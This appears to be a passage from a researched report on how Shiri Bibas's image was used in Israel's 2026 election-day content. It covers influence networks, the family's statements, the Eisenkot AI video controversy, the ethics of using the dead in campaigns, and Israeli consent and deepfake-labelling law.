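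The Shin Bet also announced on 22 October that it had identified and removed several accounts belonging to a foreign influence campaign. It acted in consultation with the State Attorney's cyber department and the Central Elections Committee. Its conclusion carries considerable weight because, as a security service, it can draw on intelligence that researchers lack. However, it did not name the countries responsible, according to *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (Rad, 2026).

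The organisations with the best access published the least, while FakeReporter published much more from weaker data. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) found that, as of March, the country had no comprehensive policy on foreign digital influence and no agency responsible for leading the response.

Accounts that look foreign may not be working for the country they claim to come from. In October, Haaretz investigated about 1,600 accounts that had promoted Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, as an alternative to the Islamic Republic the year before. It found that 185 of them interacted with Netanyahu's accounts after the official campaign period began on 27 July. Ten promoted posts that attacked Eisenkot. One account called Netanyahu "king", and another posted an AI-generated picture advertising his leadership. Palestine News Network published a detailed summary of the investigation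 in Arabic.

Haaretz also examined the audience for a Hebrew AI video that showed Netanyahu as a doctor treating three Israeli journalists for their "obsession". About 5,000 accounts interacted with it. Only a third were Israeli, and about a third of the rest, or roughly 1,100 accounts, appeared to belong to users from Iran.

The suspicious accounts came from two networks that Haaretz and its sister paper TheMarker had exposed in 2025. A private contractor with Israeli government funding ran one from Israel. Researchers thought the other probably had Israeli links too, partly because its accounts reported explosions near Tehran's Evin prison before local media did. FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute took the matter to the Central Elections Committee in the week of the Haaretz report.

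According to Radio Farda, the Persian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Haaretz reported in November that a network of fake Iranian accounts had encouraged Israelis on election day to support Netanyahu. Press TV's *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026) put the number in the hundreds. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in discrediting both Netanyahu and Pahlavi, so its coverage adds little independent support.

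There is fairly strong evidence that some of these accounts once belonged to organised campaigns, but weaker evidence that anyone directed them to help Netanyahu, because some real Iranian opponents of the Islamic Republic admire him and accounts could have changed operators since 2025. These reports do not show that Netanyahu or Likud controlled the accounts. It is also unclear whether the accounts were connected to the Iran-linked infrastructure in FakeReporter's election-day study.

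### Earlier exploitation of hostages

In the best-documented case of an influence network exploiting a hostage's family, a funeral wreath arrived at the home of Liri Elbag's parents on 7 April 2024. She was a captive in Gaza at the time, and nobody had declared her dead. The card carried a Hebrew blessing for the dead and a message that everyone knew "the country is the most important".

The message fitted a bitter argument in Israel between people who wanted a deal to free the hostages and people who thought one would damage the war effort. Elbag's mother wept in a radio interview and asked whether she had to apologise for fighting to bring her daughter back. Israelis on opposing sides accused each other of sending the wreath.

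The Shin Bet then connected it to Iran. The buyer had contacted an Israeli flower shop from a local mobile number, using a WhatsApp account that belonged to an operation called BringHomeNow. BringHomeNow imitated the name and hashtags of the Hostages Families Forum, the main group representing the families. The email address contained the name of a policeman whose body was being held in Gaza. The payer's name also matched that of someone who had bought advertisements on a popular Israeli Telegram channel, which had promoted another Iranian operation, Tears of War.

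This is strong evidence because several separate details point to the same network. Its main weakness is that INSS identified the Iranian operations using Shin Bet statements and media reports, so the study is not fully independent of the security service.

Tears of War is closer to the Bibas case in its use of images. Its operators kept a database of people killed or taken hostage, and published stylised content with photographs to inflame tensions. They also recruited Israelis, who probably did not know whom they were helping, to put up signs about the hostages. Another Iranian operation, Helpless, portrayed female hostages and murdered women as defenceless to demoralise Israeli women.

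These operations show that Iranian networks had the willingness and experience to exploit someone like Shiri Bibas, but not that Iran made the 2026 content. The wreath was unusually easy to trace because its sender had to contact a shop, give an email address and pay, none of which is needed to post a picture of her anonymously.

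## How did her family and the public respond?

A limited search of Hebrew and English coverage found no response from Shiri Bibas's family or the public to the election-day content that used her image. This does not show what her relatives thought of it, since they may have complained privately to a platform, decided not to draw attention to it, or never seen it.

On 27 November, a month after the vote, her husband, Yarden Bibas, spoke publicly against a decision to demolish the family's house in Nir Oz. ynet quoted him as calling the decision "crushing". In NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report, he described the house as both a personal memory and testimony to what had happened in the kibbutz and to the life that had existed there. Five days earlier, Walla's *רמת גן מנציחה את משפחת ביבס* (2026) had reported that Ramat Gan, a city next to Tel Aviv, would build a kindergarten complex in memory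 of Shiri, Ariel and Kfir. Neither story concerns the election content, but both show that the family's memory was still a public matter.

### What her relatives had said before

For sixteen months, relatives gave interviews, appeared at rallies and encouraged people to share pictures of Shiri and the boys, because they believed public pressure could help bring them home. Their campaign made her face familiar, but encouraging people to share her picture to help free her does not imply consent to a party's use of it after her death.

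In February 2025, after Hamas said it would hand over the bodies of Shiri and her children, relatives asked the public not to eulogise them until Israel had identified their bodies. The first body that Hamas presented as Shiri's turned out to be someone else's.

On 21 February, when the boys had been identified but Shiri was still missing, Yarden's sister Ofri Bibas Levy addressed a statement partly to Prime Minister Netanyahu. She said there was no forgiveness for abandoning them on 7 October or in captivity, and that the family had received no apology from him. She added that the family was not seeking revenge at that moment but asking for Shiri. The statement was openly political, so she cannot have based her later complaints on a belief that the family's story had no place in politics.

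Those complaints were about the details of the deaths. On the same day, the army spokesman Daniel Hagari said the boys' killers had used their "bare hands". He said that Yarden had looked him in the eye and asked that the whole world know how his children had died. Netanyahu then also described the killings in public. On 25 February, Ofri Bibas Levy protested that he was releasing such details against the family's wishes.

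Hagari's account of Yarden's request and Ofri's protest seem to conflict. Yarden may have wanted the world to know the cause of death while the wider family opposed further graphic descriptions, or he may have accepted a single announcement by the army but not repeated use by politicians. He and his sister may also have disagreed. Hagari's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with what Yarden later said himself. In an interview with the American programme *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 30 March 2025, he said that the captors had murdered his family with their bare hands. He also appealed to President Trump to stop the war and bring the remaining hostages home.

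Before the funeral on 26 February, Israeli media reported that the family did not want government ministers there. In her eulogy, Ofri Bibas Levy said that Shiri and the boys could have been saved, but that revenge had come first. She said forgiveness would mean nothing until the failures were investigated and those responsible accepted blame.

Such an investigation became one of the main issues of the 2026 election. A party that wanted a state commission of inquiry could therefore have accurately quoted the eulogy by Shiri's sister-in-law, but it could not have truthfully attributed the demand to Shiri, who was already dead when it was made.

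Most of the best-known statements came from Yarden's side of the family. With Shiri's parents dead, her sister, Dana Silberman Sitton, has as strong a claim as anyone to speak about what Shiri would have wanted. References to "the family's position" can hide differences between relatives. The statements of February 2025 show that at least one close relative objected strongly when a politician used the deaths without the family's agreement, but not how she or anyone else saw the content of October 2026.

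### The Eisenkot video

Three months before the election, Israelis argued over a campaign video that appeared to use a dead person's likeness. Netanyahu and Likud published the AI-generated video, about Gadi Eisenkot, on the night of 20 July 2026. It showed Eisenkot running with open arms towards a young man in a shirt that read "Israeli unity", then veering away at the last moment to embrace Ra'am's leader, Mansour Abbas. The video presented Eisenkot as someone who talked about unity but would depend on Arab parties to govern.

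Many viewers thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son Gal. According to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* (2026), an explosion in a Gaza tunnel killed Gal, a reservist with an army commando unit, in December 2023. Netanyahu was among the thousands of people who went to his funeral. For viewers who saw the resemblance, the video showed a bereaved father rejecting his dead son to hug a political ally.

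By Tuesday, relatives of hostages, a former Likud minister and a former army spokesman had condemned the video in posts quoted in ynetnews' *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son*. Einav Zangauker, whose son Matan spent 738 days as a hostage, wrote that when she saw Eisenkot start to run, she imagined his fallen son Gal running towards him. She wrote that a hug like that "would have warmed the heart", and blamed Netanyahu's "incitement machine".

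Gil Dickmann, whose cousin Carmel Gat was murdered in captivity, addressed Netanyahu by his first name and wrote that this was "not everyone and not now". He posted a picture of Gat with hostages who died in the same tunnel, so he too was using a dead relative's picture to make a political point.

Former minister Limor Livnat called the video "pathetic". She wrote that Arthur Finkelstein, the late American strategist who had worked for Netanyahu, would never have approved it. She contrasted Eisenkot's loss in a war Netanyahu managed with the life of Netanyahu's own son in Miami. Former army spokesman Avi Benayahu told Netanyahu that the video humiliated the prime minister himself and would harm him.

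Netanyahu's team denied any connection between the figure and Gal Eisenkot. He and Likud then released a second version that replaced the young man with a woman. Netanyahu accused "extremists online" of inventing conspiracy theories to hide that Eisenkot could not form a government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan. His adviser Jonatan Urich shared the new version with the words "For the avoidance of doubt."

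Yashar answered the political charge with a compilation of real footage of Likud politicians praising Abbas over the years. One was Amichai Chikli, by then a minister, who had said he was "very impressed" by Abbas's moderate line. The clip ended with the claim that Netanyahu could not form a government without non-Zionist parties either. Eisenkot later told Channel 13 that he had felt "deep contempt for Netanyahu and his entourage" after watching the video, according to *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times.

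The evidence does not show whether Likud intended the resemblance. The video never named the young man, and image generators often produce generic faces in which different viewers see different people. But the context made the association easy, because the man running towards the figure was a father well known to have lost a son of about that age. The prompt given to the AI tool, or any photograph supplied to it, would be much better evidence of intent than viewers' opinions. Replacing the figure does not amount to an admission, because a campaign might remove an unintended likeness just to end a damaging row.

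Likud can still be criticised even if the resemblance was accidental. Its staff knew that Eisenkot had lost a son, and they could have reviewed the finished video before publishing it. The second version kept the whole political argument, as ynetnews pointed out, so the campaign would have lost nothing by choosing a different figure at the start.

People were outraged, but the published reactions are a poor guide to Israeli opinion as a whole. Zangauker was already a prominent critic of Netanyahu. Livnat's criticism is more notable because she is a former Likud minister, but it doesn't show what the party's voters thought. Some people may have accepted Likud's denial or found the accusation opportunistic, and they had less reason to post about it.

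The response to the video was also fast largely because of how it appeared. Netanyahu published it under his own name, and its target was a rival with a large party and easy access to television. The Bibas item became known through a study of election-day content, and who posted it is unknown. The difference between the two public responses is therefore weak evidence of which use of a likeness was worse.

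Eisenkot did not object to all use of AI in campaigning. On 21 October he posted a video of AI-generated characters wishing Netanyahu a happy 77th birthday. A Hamas militant speaking from a tunnel called Netanyahu "the person who has been protecting us for 20 years". An AI-generated version of Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, promised him a bomb as a present after one more round of fighting without victory. The video also contained harsh, invented speech, but it was obvious satire and depicted Israel's enemies rather than using a dead Israeli's face.

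Other bereaved parents and relatives of hostages came under attack during the campaign. Laly Derai, whose son was killed fighting in Gaza in 2024, ran for Amcha Israel, a new far-right party that supports conscription for all. She told AFP that she faced a coordinated smear campaign, and some of her attackers accused her of betraying her son's memory. On 20 October, a post on an unofficial Facebook page for Likud supporters contrasted two mothers from hostage families. Captioned "It is us or them," it showed Talik Gvili, a Likud candidate, looking calm in front of an Israeli flag and Zangauker looking frenzied among protesters tinted red.

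Bereaved Israelis supported different parties, and some were candidates themselves, so politicians could not easily respect the dead by deferring to "the families". Derai's critics even claimed to know better than a mother what loyalty to her son required.

### Consent and harm

The usual objection to this kind of political content is that the dead person never agreed to it. Shiri Bibas could not refuse to appear, complain or publicly contradict the content, as a living person could. She left no known statement about how others might use her image after her death, and at 32, with two small children, she would have had little reason to make one.

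One reply is that consent no longer matters, because the dead have no experiences and so cannot suffer from a misleading post. The argument goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential answer in *Harm to Others* (1984), arguing that people have interests beyond their own experience, such as their reputation or their children's welfare, and that events after death can defeat those interests. On his view, the victim is the person as she was when alive. A false endorsement could wrong Shiri Bibas in this sense if she had cared about not being presented as supporting a cause she rejected.

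Feinberg's answer depends on knowing something about what Bibas cared about, and outsiders know very little about her political views. A campaign that does not know her opinion has no basis for inventing an endorsement. This uncertainty is less clearly a reason not to show a true picture of what happened to her.

Her relatives may be able to say what she believed, and they also have interests of their own, which do not depend on whether the dead can be harmed. A political post can distress them by forcing them to see her face without warning and then answer journalists' questions about it. Ofri Bibas Levy's protest in February 2025 is direct evidence that official descriptions of the deaths caused this kind of distress, even though the government presented them as fact.

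There is no obvious rule for when relatives disagree. Giving each close relative a veto would protect the person most easily hurt, but it would let one objector stop a widower from telling his own story if he wanted to. Letting the next of kin decide would be simpler, but it would give Shiri's sister no say. The case for requiring broad agreement is stronger when the use is more intrusive, so an artificial video in which Shiri speaks needs broader agreement than a memorial photograph.

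### Words the person never spoke

Synthetic speech poses a problem even when relatives fully consent. A realistic video of a dead person talking can feel like testimony, and it is persuasive because the victim herself seems to be making the request. When an actor plays a historical figure, the audience knows that a writer supplied the lines. Viewers can learn from a "made with AI" label how the video was produced, but not whether the person they see held that opinion.

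A real family photo of Shiri Bibas above the words "Vote for us" would be a milder form of the same problem, because it would imply an endorsement without inventing speech.

### The case for political use

Some deaths are political events, which is a problem for anyone who wants to ban political uses of the dead. The attack of 7 October and the fate of the hostages were central to the 2026 election. The still of Shiri Bibas holding her sons is evidence of what Hamas and other armed groups did, and of the state's failure to protect a kibbutz near the border. A rule that kept it out of campaigns would favour anyone who wanted voters to think about something else, and those with the most to gain might include the officials responsible for that failure.

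A family veto would do similar harm, because political argument would be much poorer if every mention of a dead person needed permission. Relatives deserve consideration, but they do not own the history of a national disaster. Israeli politicians routinely invoke the late prime ministers Menachem Begin and Yitzhak Rabin, and few people would expect them to ask the families first.

The comparison with prime ministers is only partly valid. Begin and Rabin sought power, took positions and left public records that anyone can use to check claims about them. Shiri Bibas did not choose a public role. She became famous because armed men abducted her and someone filmed it, so voters cannot infer her views on parties, conscription or a commission of inquiry from her fame.

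The argument from political speech is therefore strongest for truthful uses of the public record. A candidate could show the still image of the abduction, describe it accurately and argue that the government should answer for 7 October, even if some relatives disliked the advertisement. Decency would still be a reason to warn the relatives and leave out graphic detail. The argument barely supports a fabricated appeal attributed to Shiri Bibas, because the candidate could make every factual and political point without it.

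### A son's appeal and a dead president's endorsement

The case of Joaquin Oliver tests how much a family's consent can justify. A gunman killed Joaquin, 17, at his school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. Before the 2020 US election, the first presidential election in which he would have been old enough to vote, his parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, released a video called *Unfinished Votes*. In it, an AI-generated Joaquin asked people to vote in his place for politicians who would act on gun violence.

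The video avoided several wrongs that a party might commit by using Shiri Bibas's likeness without permission. Joaquin's parents commissioned it, explained publicly why, and accepted the distress of seeing it. Their campaign against gun violence was also directly connected to his death. They did not use an anonymous account, so viewers could judge the message as theirs.

His parents' consent did not make the script Joaquin's words. He had never seen the 2020 campaign, and they could only infer what he would have said about it. Someone could support their right to speak about his death and still reasonably object that his face and voice gave their opinion extra force. The case suggests that relatives' consent removes much of the harm to them but does little to solve the problem of invented testimony.

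A case in Indonesia was almost the opposite. In January 2024, about a month before national elections, Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted an AI-generated video of Suharto, the former general who ruled the country for three decades with Golkar as his political organization and died in 2008. In the video, Suharto introduced himself as Indonesia's second president and urged people to vote for Golkar's candidates. It received more than 4.7 million views on X. Aksa said openly that the video was made with AI and that he wanted to remind people how much their votes mattered.

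The video of Suharto endorsing Golkar was much easier to defend than the use of Shiri Bibas's image. He had spent his career asking Indonesians to support Golkar, so the endorsement matched his known loyalties, and voters could hardly have believed he was alive. His rule was also a legitimate subject for debate. A defender could describe the video as a modern version of the speeches and portraits parties have always used.

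Yet Suharto had never said anything about the 2024 candidates. The video turned his past support for a party into an instruction about a future election, and it showed him as a kindly elder while leaving out the repression of his rule. Critics objected that Golkar had revived a dictator to win votes. His children's permission would not have answered their objection, because the people with most reason to object included survivors of his government's abuses and the families of those it killed.

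A dead leader's public record makes an imitation of him more plausible, and openness about the use of AI makes it less deceptive, but neither gives a party the right to make him speak for a new campaign. Golkar could have played one of his real speeches instead. The case against inventing an appeal by Shiri Bibas would be even stronger, because she left no political record to base it on. If the October content used only a genuine picture, the judgement would depend on what the post claimed and whether her relatives had agreed to it.

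## What rules applied to using a dead person's likeness in election content?

Israeli law restricted the use of terror victims' names and likenesses in election propaganda long before generative AI. It requires written consent from the victim, or from the family if the victim is dead. In July 2026 the Knesset added a duty to label deepfakes. Both rules work best against a party that publishes under its own name, and protect relatives much less from an anonymous account on election day.

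### The family's written consent

The consent rule is section 2B(a) of the Elections (Modes of Propaganda) Law of 1959. The Knesset's *חוק הבחירות (דרכי תעמולה) (תיקון מס' 18), התשס"א-2000* (2000) introduced it to protect members of the security forces wounded or killed because of their service, and victims of hostile acts as defined in a 1970 compensation law. To use a dead victim's likeness, a campaign needs written consent from one family member, and no other family member may have objected in writing.

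Shiri Bibas almost certainly counts as a victim of a hostile act because of her abduction, whichever account of her death is true.

The amendment defines family as a spouse, a parent, or a child or sibling aged 18 or over. The publicly known relatives who qualify are Yarden Bibas and Shiri's sister, Dana Silberman Sitton. Either could block a campaign from using Shiri's image by objecting in writing. Ofri Bibas Levy, who protested publicly in February 2025, could not, because the definition does not include sisters-in-law. A party that wanted to use the still from the abduction video would also need Yarden's consent for Ariel and Kfir.

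The rule therefore gives each close relative a veto, but only if the relative objects in writing. A campaign with one relative's written consent could lawfully publish before the others had heard of the plan. It is unclear from the text whether a campaign must take the content down if a relative objects after publication.

The rule covers a person's likeness whether it appears in a family photograph or a synthetic video. Sohlberg (2026), in *תב"כ 87/26*, supports this reading. The decision concerned a campaign video by Gadi Eisenkot that showed AI-generated soldiers. Likud argued that the video exploited the army's public standing. Eisenkot's side replied that anyone can generate soldiers with AI, so he had gained no unfair access to public property. Sohlberg rejected this argument, reasoning that generated figures in army uniform use the uniform just as actors wearing it would. By the same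 logic, an AI-generated image of Shiri Bibas would still use her likeness.

ynet describes the Bibas item with the same Hebrew noun, *dmut*, that the Knesset used in section 2B(a). This is weak evidence of a breach, because the word is common and ynet does not report that FakeReporter accused anyone of breaking the section.

The rule covers only election propaganda, so it does not apply to a news report or a memorial post. It also does not protect the dead in general. In July, Netanyahu's adviser Jonatan Urich posted a video of figures resembling Hassan Nasrallah, Yahya Sinwar and other dead enemies of Israel playing backgammon in hell. Their relatives could not have used section 2B(a) against it.

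Sohlberg noted that another paragraph of section 2B, on linking the army with a party, applies only in the 90 days before a vote. If the consent rule has the same limit, it covered election day but not the Likud video with a figure resembling Eisenkot's dead son, which came out 99 days before the vote.

### The duty to label deepfakes

The labelling duty is new. ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling* reported that the lawmaker Eitan Ginzburg had asked Sohlberg to adopt safeguards before the campaign. The Knesset then legislated late, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 16 July, little more than three months before the vote. The Israel Democracy Institute's opinion on the bill, *הצעת חוק הבחירות לכנסת העשרים ושש (הוראות מיוחדות ותיקוני חקיקה), התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), is dated 21 June.

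The law added section 2A2, which expires a year after the election. The lawyer Yaron Meiri quoted it in a warning letter to Urich and Likud on 29 July. The section defines a deepfake as visual or audio content that features a person, place, event, document or object, and that was created digitally or altered materially but may look or sound like an original recording. A person who publishes deepfake election propaganda must disclose, clearly and prominently, that the content is not an original recording. The duty applies to any "person", so it binds private users as well as parties.

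Sohlberg's detailed rules took effect on 26 July. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*, summarise them:

- On an image, the notice must be at least 5 per cent of the image's height or 10 points, whichever is greater.
- On a video, the notice must stay on screen from beginning to end.
- In an audio clip, a voice must read the notice at the start and again at the end.
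- Publishers may use a standard symbol instead of text, with one symbol for generated content and another for altered content.

A publisher who follows these rules is presumed to have complied with the labelling duty, but Ravia and Hammer point out that this presumption doesn't extend to other laws. A genuine photograph of Shiri Bibas needs no deepfake label, even if its caption is false.

The law is harder to apply to satire. Meiri, writing as an advocate, argued that it has no exception for satire and that even the backgammon video needed a label. But the definition covers only content that may pass as authentic, which leaves room for obvious satire, and a viewer could hardly mistake a cartoonish scene in hell for an original recording.

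### The order against Smotrich's video

On the day the labelling rules took effect, Sohlberg ordered Bezalel Smotrich and his Religious Zionism party to remove a video about Eisenkot. The video showed a figure resembling Eisenkot shaking hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, and Mansour Abbas of Ra'am then joining them. The meeting never took place. Yashar and the association Voters in Israel had petitioned against the video.

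A caption disclosed the use of AI, but Sohlberg found it inadequate because of its wording and the way Facebook displays posts. Users would not always notice it. The subheading of ynet's report places the disclosure at the end of the video, while the passage the report quotes from the decision describes a label beside the video. The quoted description fits his reasoning better.

The ruling depended on whether a realistic depiction of something that never happened could mislead voters. Sohlberg held that the scene suggested a political link between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas that did not exist. Meiri's letter describes a stricter test, which requires a near certainty of real deception, and adds that the respondents had to pay 10,000 shekels in costs. According to Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026), the order covered every digital platform under the respondents'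 control.

The legal basis was section 13 of the 1959 law, which prohibits unfair interference with a party's election propaganda, rather than the new labelling duty. In March 2026, before section 2A2 existed, Sohlberg told Likud to take down an edited picture of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid with the leaders of the Arab parties and to pay 8,500 shekels, Israel National News reported. Bennett's side had also asked for a published clarification that the picture was doctored, according to S. Horowitz's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*.

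Section 13 fits the use of Shiri Bibas's image less well than it fits Smotrich's video, which harmed a rival candidate. An invented endorsement from Bibas would mainly wrong her and her family, though a rival party could still argue that it deceived voters and distorted the election. A case under the consent rule would be simpler because it wouldn't require proof of deception.

### Complaints and penalties

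Complaints go to the committee's chair as petitions for an injunction under section 17B. Petitioners need not be parties or candidates. In Sohlberg's *תב"כ 16/26* (2026), a private lawyer, Shachar Ben Meir, challenged videos of Itamar Ben-Gvir on a police boat and touring a prison. A relative of Shiri Bibas could presumably petition too, with a stronger personal interest than a stranger.

Petitioners usually send the publisher a warning first. Yashar's *מכתב התראה בעניין הפרת חוק הבחירות (דרכי תעמולה), התשי"ט–1959* (2026) gave Likud and Urich 24 hours to remove or label a video of Netanyahu and President Trump laughing about Eisenkot. Yashar also demanded that Likud identify the video as its own propaganda. It argued that because Urich worked for the party, a post on his personal account could trigger section 2A1, which requires an election advertisement to name who ordered it. This argument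 matters for content that first appears on an aide's account.

The chair can order a publisher to remove content and pay the petitioner's costs. If the publisher disobeys, the chair has a court's powers to punish contempt. The Knesset also allowed party lists to be fined, after a hearing, when someone acting for them breaks an order. The state can deduct up to 10 per cent of a party's public funding to collect a fine.

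These powers are stronger than the modest costs awards suggest, but the heavy penalties apply only after someone defies an order. A party that publishes a fake in the morning and removes it promptly when told to may pay only a few thousand shekels. The Jerusalem Post warned in an editorial that campaigns might decide that is worth paying.

### Are the rules aimed at the wrong things?

In a 24 August commentary headlined "The message is allowed, the pixel is forbidden", a Walla commentator complained that the committee was supposed to confront deepfakes, bots and disinformation, but had to spend hours deciding whether a cannon visible for a few seconds was a misuse of army property. These disputes could be very small. In Sohlberg's *תב"כ 101/26* (2026), for example, Likud petitioned against footage of soldiers in a 23-second clip by Bennett.

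In the Eisenkot case, Sohlberg addressed a related worry, that rules about images might restrict political debate. He answered that the Knesset had chosen to limit the use of the army in campaigns, that candidates could express the same message by other means, and that the concern might carry more weight in less clear-cut cases. He found that Eisenkot's video used soldiers repeatedly and tied the army to the candidate.

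He also said the rule exists to stop office-holders from gaining an advantage through public resources, to keep those resources for everyone, and to protect the political neutrality of public bodies. Those are good reasons to regulate soldiers in campaign videos even when nobody is deceived, but they are a weaker answer to Walla's complaint about how the committee spent its time.

The Smotrich order shows that the chair acted against real deception, but speed is the more serious problem. Eisenkot published his video on 10 July, Likud petitioned on 21 July, and Sohlberg ordered the video's removal on 6 August. He had declined to issue an interim order, partly because the video had already been online for 11 days and partly because the case raised several legal questions. After a similar delay, an order against a video published on election day would be useless because voting would be over.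 The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel’s First Elections in the Age of AI Will Test the Integrity* makes the same criticism of social media companies, arguing that the election is over by the time they respond.

### Privacy, defamation and the platforms

Other Israeli laws give relatives little help. The Defamation Law of 1965 treats defamation of a dead person like defamation of a living one, but rules out a civil suit. Close relatives, including a spouse or sibling, can only ask for a criminal prosecution, which requires intent to harm. A false claim that Shiri Bibas supported a party might not be defamatory, since many people would see nothing shameful in supporting it.

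The Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 lets close relatives sue over an invasion of privacy during a person's lifetime if the person died within six months of it. This provision does not cover a post published years after the death. Relatives might argue that the post invaded their own privacy, but that would be hard to show when the picture is of someone else. Section 2B preserves existing privacy law but does not extend it to the dead.

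The platforms' own rules were also narrow, and none gave relatives a general veto over the use of a dead person's face. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, largely switched from removing manipulated media to labelling it. It continued to remove content that breaks another rule, such as its ban on voter interference. X prohibits deceptive synthetic or manipulated media that are likely to cause harm, and can label or remove them. It has also let relatives request the removal of images showing a person's death, but the still of Shiri Bibas shows her alive. Telegram's terms have mainly covered matters such as spam, scams and public calls to violence, and have included no general duty to label synthetic media. The companies revise these policies often, so the wording in force on 27 October may have differed.

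### Three versions on election day

If a party had posted an AI video on the morning of the vote in which Shiri Bibas asked people to support it, a correct label would have satisfied section 2A2. The video would still have broken section 2B(a) without written consent from Yarden Bibas or Dana Silberman Sitton.

An order within hours is most realistic in this case. The party has lawyers and known accounts, and Sohlberg would only need to ask for the consent letter, not analyze the video. A petition filed that morning would also avoid the delay that counted against Likud in the Eisenkot case. However, the petitioner would not have time for a 24-hour warning like Yashar's, because the polls would close before it expired. The order would remove the party's copies but not those other users had already saved and reposted.

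If the party had consent and neither relative objected, section 2B(a) would not bar the video. A challenger would have to rely on section 13 and explain how a clearly labelled video deceived anyone, a question that would be much harder to decide in a day.

An anonymous user who posted a realistic AI video without a label would break both the labelling duty and the consent rule. A real photograph with an invented quotation would break only the consent rule, provided the post was election propaganda. In either case, an injunction works only if someone obeys it, and finding the user could take weeks. Relatives could report the post to the platform, which might label it, remove it or do nothing before the polls closed.

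A petition could still work against a politician who reposted the content. The duty to label covers anyone who "publishes" a deepfake, and that word seems broad enough to include reposting. This reading could be disputed, because Sohlberg's orders against Smotrich, Likud and Eisenkot all concerned original publishers. Stopping a prominent account from sharing the post could reduce its audience more than removing the first copy.

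A foreign network would be formally subject to the same prohibitions but could ignore the chair's order, a point The Jerusalem Post made about the labelling rules in general. The Shin Bet and the State Attorney's cyber department could ask a platform to remove the network's accounts. The platform could remove them for using false identities, without deciding whether the picture of Shiri Bibas was authentic. But someone would first have to recognise the network, and attribution usually takes more than a few hours.

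For anonymous and foreign posts, a public correction is the remedy most likely to arrive in time. The Central Elections Committee issued one about the ballot-slip claim, and it could announce that a supposed appeal by Shiri Bibas was fake. This would also draw attention to the post, so her relatives might reasonably prefer to contact the platform privately.

A search of news coverage found no complaint, petition or order about the Bibas content. One may have been filed without being reported, since the press does not cover every petition and Likud's challenge to Bennett's clip was already number 101 in the committee's files for this election. If Bibas's relatives did not know who had posted the content, they would have had nobody to name in a petition.
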